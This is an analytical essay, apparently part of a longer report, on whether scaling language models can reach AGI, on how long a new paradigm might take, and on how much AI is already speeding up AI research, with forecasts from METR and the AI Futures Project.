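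Some critics think that language models don't reason at all. They think a model answers a new question by interpolating, which means blending the answers to similar questions in its training data. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for the idea.

Gary Marcus has made the case most persistently. In his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that larger networks would not become reliable, and that developers should combine them with symbolic AI, software that uses explicit facts and rules. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues later supplied some of the best evidence for his view. In 2024 they changed the names and numbers in school word problems, and the models they tested got more of them wrong. Accuracy fell much further when they added an irrelevant detail, though neither change should trouble someone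 who understands the arithmetic.

The mathematics of 2026 is very hard to explain as blending old answers, because Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to blend. It presumably combined known ideas in a new way, as mathematicians do, and a critic who calls this interpolation needs to explain how reasoning would differ.

Marcus can still claim to be partly right. Lean, which checked the Riemann proof, is symbolic software, so the year's most trustworthy AI reasoning came from a neural network working with a symbolic program. This looks something like the hybrid he recommended. In the survey for the AAAI report, 61.8% of those who answered the relevant question thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. It's hard to say whether the proof meets that standard, because Lean checked every step but didn't come up with the ideas.

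The weaker claim, that models reason unreliably, has held up much better. Models can prove theorems, but when they designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found no use for any of them. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether more scaling will fix such failures or whether they reflect a fundamental limit.

François Chollet makes a more precise argument than Marcus. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model can have many skills without being very intelligent. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to measure that efficiency. On the first version, four years of building larger models raised the score only from 0% with GPT-3 to about 5% with GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, which Chollet called a breakthrough. He had been right that bigger pretraining runs wouldn't solve the puzzles, but o3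 disproved the stronger claim that language models never would.

### Imitating people

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. If an engineer wrote that a bridge would hold, pretraining makes the model better at predicting that sentence, even if the bridge collapsed. Sutton wants systems that have goals, act on the world and learn from the results.

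Supporters of scaling often quote Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which says that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton thinks language models may turn out to be among the methods that lose, because they get so much of their knowledge from people. Go offers a precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a champion in 2016, started by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and beat it 100 games to 0.

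However, Go is unusually easy to learn without human examples, because even when both players move at random, one of them has to win, so there is always a success to learn from. A network that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a correct proof to learn from, so it needs to imitate people first.

The sceptic in Patel's debate also worried that a model might inherit the results of people's thinking without the ability to produce them, much as a modern student can know more physics than Plato without being more intelligent. The worry was reasonable in 2023, but models have since produced results that no person had, so starting by imitating people doesn't limit a model to what people already know.

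Sutton gave no date by which other methods would overtake language models, so his prediction hasn't failed. The companies have moved towards his view in one respect, by putting much more compute into reinforcement learning. But this training mostly uses problems that someone has chosen and software can score. Sutton has in mind a system that learns more like an animal, throughout its life and from whatever happens to it.

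### Is research now the bottleneck?

Sutskever divides recent AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but it led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He now thinks that 100 times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field is back, with bigger computers, in an age of research.

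Sutskever argues that new ideas don't need the largest computers. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 of 2017's graphics processors, which he thinks equal about two current ones. Patel objected that the transformer won people over only because it kept working at larger scales, so a company with 50 promising ideas and little compute might not be able to tell which is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company has raised $3 billion and that its bigger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers.

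He and LeCun both run companies whose value depends on the leading laboratories having missed something. The laboratories have even more money invested in the opposite view, so financial interest is a poor guide to which side is right.

In the interview, Sutskever said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, after some readers took the interview to mean that progress was about to stop. According to The Decoder, he still expects "something important" to be missing.

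The first part of that forecast looked accurate in 2026, when OpenAI's base models started improving quickly again. Research probably contributed a lot to this, but much of it seems to have gone into making larger versions of the same kind of model, whereas Sutskever is looking for a different way for models to learn. The second part is hard to test because he says he can't freely discuss his ideas about what is missing, and because a model could get better at everything people measure without proving him wrong.

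### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite a survey from the same March 2025 AAAI report as evidence that most of the field agrees with them. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) reported this as apparent support for LeCun, who had just said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

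The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. AAAI opened the survey to its whole community and counted whoever replied, so the respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers. Relatively few of them are likely to have worked on the largest models.

Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% is about 200 people.

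A bigger problem is that "scaling up current approaches" is ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the shortcomings the report identifies include long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past events. A respondent who thought AGI needed better memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect the leading companies to improve memory within a few years. These companies have never relied on scale alone, as their turn to reinforcement learning showed.

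*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a more useful distinction, between evolutions of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. It counts topics that many researchers already work on with the largest models as evolutions, and predicts that AGI will need some of them. A paradigm shift is more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. *Position* (2026), which argues for agentic systems as the way to AGI, also claims that scaling a single model brings diminishing returns. But companies already build agents out of language models, so the paper's proposal is to do more of what they do now.

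Sutskever, one of the critics, isn't sure whether it counts as scaling if a developer finds a new way to train models and then uses a great deal of compute on it. The survey doesn't show how many of the 76% expected current methods to fail and how many expected them only to need improvement. It is also 21 months old, so its respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or any of AI's 2026 results in mathematics.

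### Does needing something new put AGI far off?

The critics' own forecasts don't support what people on both sides tend to assume, that if language models can't become AGI, then AGI must be a long way off. Sutskever thinks nobody yet knows how to build a system that learns as well as a person, but when Patel asked him when one might exist, he said 5 to 20 years. Counted from November 2025, that is 2030 to 2045, almost the same range that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023.

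LeCun's estimate isn't much longer. Sarma and colleagues quote him in October 2024 as saying that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm is not a good reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

Conversely, someone could believe that language models will become AGI with enough compute, but expect it to take until the 2040s because they think growth in compute is about to slow.

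Patel's 2023 essay shows how easily the question of whether scaling can reach AGI is confused with the question of whether AGI will arrive soon. He put a 70% probability on scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, reaching AGI by 2040. He put the other 30% on the sceptic being right that language models, and anything roughly like them, won't work. Some quite different method might still succeed by then, so the 30% is not the probability of no AGI before 2040.

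Sarma and colleagues describe the more pessimistic view that current systems can't become AGI and also can't invent whatever would, because inventing it takes a kind of creative leap they can't make. If so, AGI's arrival would depend entirely on human researchers. This view became harder to believe once AI started solving famous open problems, although finding a proof is different from finding a new way for machines to learn.

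The RAND researchers expect training runs that cost $10 billion or more to provide the best evidence on whether language models are enough to reach AGI. By 80,000 Hours' cost estimates, those runs should begin around 2028 or 2029. Both sides expect higher benchmark scores, so the deciding evidence would be whether the models handle unfamiliar problems much more reliably, especially long ones and ones that require working out causes. Researchers would need a test that can tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation, and they don't yet know how to design one.

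## If a new paradigm is needed, how long might it take?

Even if today's language models can't become AGI, the next paradigm could arrive soon. A simple statistical rule gives a 36% chance of an advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind these models, within 5 years of the end of 2026, and a 69% chance within 20 years. Turning that advance into AGI could take years more, and the chances fall a lot if AGI needs two such advances.

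### A rule for waiting times

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models are a dead end and asks how different their replacement would have to be. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. So he thinks AGI might need a replacement for the transformer or, at most, an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

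He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer appeared 9 years ago, so he expects to wait about 9 more years for an advance of that size. He expects to wait 16 years for one like deep learning.

This sounds too simple to be worth much, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can follow from ignorance about how often advances happen:

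1. Suppose advances arrive at a constant rate of k per year. The chance that none arrives in the next t years is e^(−kt).
2. Nobody knows k, so treat every value as equally likely at first.
3. No advance has arrived for t₀ years. That would be unlikely if k were high, so give each value of k a weight of e^(−k·t₀).
4. Average the chance in step 1 over all values of k, using those weights.

The result is:

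chance of still waiting after t more years = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance is one half when t = t₀, so the median wait equals the time since the last advance. The next advance has a 25% chance of coming within a third of that time, which is 3 years for an advance like the transformer and a little over 5 for one like deep learning.

| Last comparable advance | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
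|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 24% | 38% | 56% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 8% | 14% | 25% |

Alexander doesn't calculate the last row. It would apply to someone who thinks AGI needs a much deeper break with current methods than he does.

The rule also gives a 10% chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 81 years, because k could be close to zero. The forecast gets later the longer we go without such an advance. If none has arrived by the end of 2031, 14 years after the transformer, the median wait would be another 14 years.

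Sutskever forecast that AI would learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, and *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* criticises him for giving no evidence. Lindy's law doesn't really supply any. For an advance like the transformer, it gives only a 33% probability of arrival in 5 to 20 years, with 36% for less than 5 years and 31% for more than 20.

### Development time and a second advance

A new design takes time to become useful. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of those years went into scaling up, and a new paradigm would develop faster because the computers already exist. The largest model in the original transformer paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took over 10,000 times as much. A company with today's data centres could scale up by that much in months.

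But ChatGPT wasn't AGI, and if the critics are right, the transformer still hasn't led to AGI after nine years. The delay could therefore be much longer than five years. On the other hand, someone may already have published the key idea without others recognizing its importance, since few people in 2017 could have known how much the transformer would matter.

AGI might also need two advances, the second building on the first. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives the same waiting-time formula from a model that can also handle several advances. In that model, the chance of two advances within t years is (t/(t₀ + t))², the square of the chance of one.

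| What AGI needs | Like the transformer: 5 years | 20 years | Like deep learning: 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advance, then 2 years of development | 25% | 67% | 16% | 53% |
| One advance, then 5 years of development | 0% | 63% | 0% | 48% |
| Two advances, no delay | 13% | 48% | 6% | 31% |
| Two advances, then 5 years of development | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |

Development time matters most for early dates. A five-year delay rules out AGI by this route before the end of 2031 but barely changes the chance by 2046. Needing a second advance lowers the chance of AGI at both ends of the 5-to-20-year range. For advances like the transformer, it moves the median from 2035 to about 2048, just past the end of that range.

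### How much should anyone trust the rule?

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that people should use rules like this only when they know of no particular timescale for what they are predicting. One example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that by 1996 hadn't won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming they were as likely as any other team to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second estimate was better because it used a relevant fact about baseball.

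Forecasters can also use facts about AI research, most importantly how often big advances have come, how many people are looking for the next one, and whether such advances are getting harder to find.

Alexander's list of landmark advances has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, then a 7-year gap before the transformer. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of the next advance by 1985, but it came in 2010. Under the rule, there was a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. Someone using it in 2014 would have expected to wait four years for the next advance, and the transformer came in three. Two cases are too few to show that the rule works.

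The length of the gap also depends on what counts as an advance. Researchers popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1986. The LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, followed in 1997. Progress was slow partly because funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s (the "AI winters"). Neural networks also needed much faster chips and more data than anyone had. A new paradigm today might still lack the right data, but it is much less likely to wait decades for chips.

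If we count the advances of 1967, 2010 and 2017 together, Sevilla and Erdil's recommended formula gives a 22% chance of another within 5 years and 58% within 20. These figures are close to those in the deep-learning row, and they are probably a fairer starting point than figures based on the transformer alone because they take the slow decades into account.

Growth in AI research could bring a new paradigm sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, an average increase of 9% a year. If the chance of an advance depends on the amount of research rather than the number of years, and research keeps growing at that rate, the chance of an advance like the transformer within 5 years rises from 36% to about 50%, and the chance within 20 years from 69% to 89%.

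This is too optimistic if advances are getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling chip density on the usual schedule now takes over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The extra researchers only kept progress going at about the same pace. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the wider claim, arguing that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates and that the obstacle is getting them to market.

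Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty, and that AI research is growing fast enough to more than offset it. The evidence on growth is mixed. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). But total AI publications grew only 6.3% in 2024. Many of the new researchers work on improving language models, which may not help anyone find a replacement. AI could speed up the search, although *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that AI agents' ideas were more concentrated than those in human papers.

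**The right advance.** The most serious problem with the rule is that it predicts when an advance of a certain size will come, but not whether that advance will supply what AGI still lacks. The next advance as big as the transformer might transform robotics without improving scientific judgement. If each advance of that size has an even chance of being the right one, the chance of getting the right one is 22% within 5 years, rather than 36%, and 53% within 20 years, rather than 69%.

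Rules of this kind are especially unreliable for events that have never happened. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from little more than the amount of AI research since 1956. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The standard version of the rule gave 20%, but only by assuming a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. With more plausible starting odds, his central estimate was 8%, and other choices he found reasonable gave 1% to 18%. Alexander's version is more reliable because it concerns advances as big as the transformer, which have happened before.

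### Would existing chips and data suit it?

The transformer's history suggests that a better paradigm can look only modestly better in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs on the same kind of text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023's models, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. That extrapolation is very long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

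If the next paradigm behaves the same way, today's data centres would be a big advantage, because a company could quickly test a promising idea at the scale where it starts to work well. A small laboratory might abandon the same idea after an unimpressive result.

But a new method might not run well on existing chips. The transformer suited them because it can process a whole passage of training text in parallel. A method that has to learn from one event before moving on to the next would leave much of a modern chip idle. Data could be an even bigger obstacle, especially for systems that learn by acting in the physical world.

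A huge gain on hardware that companies already own would also be unusual. *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay that expects a sudden leap to far more powerful AI, concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. It lists wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin among the exceptions.

### The main candidates

World models, which predict the physical effects of an action, have the clearest recent results. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) presents one based on LeCun's principle of predicting an abstract description of a scene instead of every pixel. The user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The model predicts the outcome of many sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to the picture.

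The researchers trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, much as loss does for language models. Larger versions were also better at controlling a real robot arm. Those with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could solve the object-handling tasks. That is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, so developers could scale these models up much further with the chips they already have.

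They have much less data. The training set combined 23 public collections but had only 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, about as long as a person is awake in 14 months. Ordinary video can make up for some of the shortage. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and then needed just 62 hours of robot data to control a robot arm, and none of that data came from the arm itself. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels. Clearing a dinner table is still much harder than picking up objects because it takes much longer plans. *H-JEPA* (2026) is an attempt to make such plans possible by stacking several world models, with the higher ones predicting over longer periods.

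There is much less public evidence of progress on systems that keep learning after release. Building them is one of Sutskever's aims at Safe Superintelligence, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little is known about the company beyond its funding. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggests a commercial reason for slow progress. Companies replace their models every few months, so a customer's specially trained copy would soon be out of date and the learning would have to start again. Another commenter points out that continual learning is not much use unless it is also efficient. If a person needs 5 or 10 demonstrations of a task, an assistant that needs 100 times as many would have to watch it 500 to 1,000 times.

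Sutton's preferred approach, learning from experience, has worked best in games such as Go. Reinforcement learning has brought part of this approach to language models, but nobody has shown a system that keeps learning from experience across many kinds of task for as long as it runs.

Program synthesis means searching for a short program that explains a few examples, then running it on new cases. It appeals to researchers such as Chollet because people also seem to work out a rule from very little data. So far, its success has come largely through language models. For example, Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 used a language model to write small scripts, which they then reused.

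The current paradigm already partly includes learning from experience and program synthesis, so a clear switch to a new one is less likely than Alexander's list of landmarks suggests. Language models may instead change gradually, which would make it hard to agree on when the new paradigm began.

### What a stall would do to investment

Alexander expects a failure of scaling to cause only a few months of confusion. He thinks AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while the old one still works, but would quickly try every alternative they already had once it stopped working. Scaling would then continue from where it left off.

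Finding a new paradigm would be difficult if funding disappeared. Some of the largest technology companies already spend more cash than they bring in, largely because they expect AI to keep improving. Stanford HAI finds that AI investment is heavily concentrated in a small number of companies and deals, so a few boards could cut most of it within months. They would probably cut new data centres first, then the largest training runs.

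A stall probably wouldn't bring back the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, because current models are already useful. According to Stanford HAI, by early 2026 generative AI was worth about $172 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid for it. Companies would still earn money from those models and would still have the chips they had bought. With less reason to use those chips for ever-larger training runs, companies could run more experiments on new ideas.

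If a crash permanently halved the effort going into the search, the chance of an advance like the transformer within 20 years would fall from 69% to 53% under this rule. The delay would be significant, but smaller than the delay from needing two advances instead of one. The crash might slow progress more afterwards, if there was no money to scale up the new method.

AI companies would be the first to see scaling fail, when their large training runs kept ending with a higher loss than the companies had predicted from smaller runs. Outsiders couldn't check this without knowing how much compute each run had used.

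They would have to look for indirect signs. One would be a year or more in which the best ECI scores rose much more slowly than the 13 points a year of 2025, even though training compute kept growing. If compute growth slowed too, the cause might just be a lack of money. Another sign would be larger models that kept improving at mathematics and programming but not at work that computers can't easily check, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A third would be companies moving chips from big training runs to small experiments. One disappointing model wouldn't be enough, as the premature talk of a pretraining wall in 2024 showed.

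## Does AI's own work on AI research shorten the wait?

AI is probably already bringing AGI closer by speeding up AI research, though outsiders can't check by how much. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. After reading that estimate, one forecasting group moved its forecast for an AI that can replace human AI researchers to 2027. That is earlier than the 5-to-20-year range, even counting from 2023, but such a system would not necessarily be an AGI.

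AI's work on AI research could shorten the wait through a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) splits into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. A better model does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces a better model. The weakest stage limits how much the loop speeds up progress.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A large speed-up in coding produces a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher finishes the same work about 1.8 times as fast, assuming the other half takes as long as before.

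1. Ten hours of work now take five and a half, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done.
2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute are equally important, a standard formula in economics (Cobb-Douglas) makes the rate of finding better methods proportional to the square root of labour. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.35.
3. Better methods are only part of progress, because larger training runs also contribute. If methods account for 60% of it, the overall rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.35, or 1.21 times the old one.

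Coding ten times faster therefore makes AI progress about 21% faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reasons similarly in *My picture of the present in AI*. He estimated that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same reasoning backwards, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast, which takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the new pace they might need to be about ten times as fast. Cotra means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which helps far more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

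### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers gave to AI agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

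These percentages don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Staff choose what to hand over, and a job that takes a few hours is a small piece of a research project. Their choices could also hide progress, because researchers who trust the agents more will probably give them harder tasks.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so a model that misjudges what it means to lead a project could distort the result. The increase is more convincing than the 26% figure itself, unless newer models also rate more generously.

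Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This skill is more relevant than writing code, but the test covers one decision at a time, and researchers can take months to find out that a direction is bad.

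### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

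The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice the historical rate, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

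The evidence for a sustained speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models continue the faster trend, which is harder to explain as a one-off. But when METR included every developer's models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

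METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that something other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had credited human research for the jump in scores with its Mythos Preview model in spring 2026. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

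The 80% is the hardest of these numbers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it. METR's access is a good reason to take its judgment seriously, but anyone who relies on the 80% is trusting METR without being able to fully check its argument.

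Anthropic's public and private statements also differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

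### Turning a speed-up into a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told it month by month around a fictional company. The group's later AI Futures Model replaces the story with a simulation, and dates three milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
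- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how automation changes the pace of progress. At first it based that estimate only on METR's time horizon, which was awkward because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

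They also gave a simple version of the uplift method that can be worked by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes uplift minus one about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

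The doubling time depends heavily on self-reports. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean that uplift minus one doubled every two months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because the second survey involved an unusually strong model and partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

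METR's report then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives almost the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress that much by November.

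The group kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7 figure. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the matching futures had slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. After weighing these results, every forecaster in the group expected the milestone to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

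A model that gave METR's result less than a 4% chance is a shaky basis for further predictions. Filtering keeps the few simulated futures that happen to match it, but if the model left out the real cause of the acceleration, those futures could be just as wrong about 2027. The group acknowledged that it couldn't establish why the model failed. The simpler methods offer some reassurance, but several of them extrapolate from the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

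### How the group's dates have moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the group's most likely year, medians somewhat later | Same |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

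The dates in the middle three rows are medians. Both men's medians moved about two years earlier between the start of 2026 and August. The last row is more striking than it looks because its milestone is harder to reach than those in the rows above it.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the first of these shifts. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling time came mostly from measurements, but the lower requirement was a judgment that no new test result could have settled.

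This group has moved its dates in both directions, as forecasters should when evidence arrives. But medians that shift by two years in about seven months are not accurate to the nearest year. The stated ranges showed this uncertainty better than the headlines did. In August, Eli Lifland gave an 80% probability that an Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

In August the group judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the original *AI 2027* scenario had predicted, and in November it judged that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress before METR's report, thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

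### Are researchers really ten times faster?

Cotra's estimate that researchers need to be about ten times as fast fits the figure of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. But the staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, which people answered with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up from AI would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, because extra people are a poor substitute for faster ones. It should also prefer losing 91% of the compute it uses for experiments to losing those models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

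OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best current models, which Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. His comparison is somewhat unfair, because the alternative OpenAI offered was GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so the answers measure only what researchers have gained since December 2025. They also come from a different company. Even so, GPT-5.2 would have had to be remarkably useful to account for the gap between 1.3 and 12.

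Other surveys give lower numbers than the polls. METR (2026) asked technical workers in the spring how AI had changed their work, and the median answers were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. Speed can rise more than value when many of the extra tasks people finish matter little. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

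AI has become so popular with developers that it is hard to measure cleanly how much it speeds up their work. METR had been comparing how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. By February, METR (2026) considered the new results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the biggest gains were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times is probably too low.

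Measuring code output avoids relying on self-reports but requires other assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer.

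### Experiments need compute too

Tadepalli's stronger objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas would want to give them more chips for testing them. In Greenblatt's model, running experiments on twice the usual trend in compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If the effects multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 out of METR's 1.9 to explain. AI could still be the largest cause, but it would need to speed up labour by much less than ten times.

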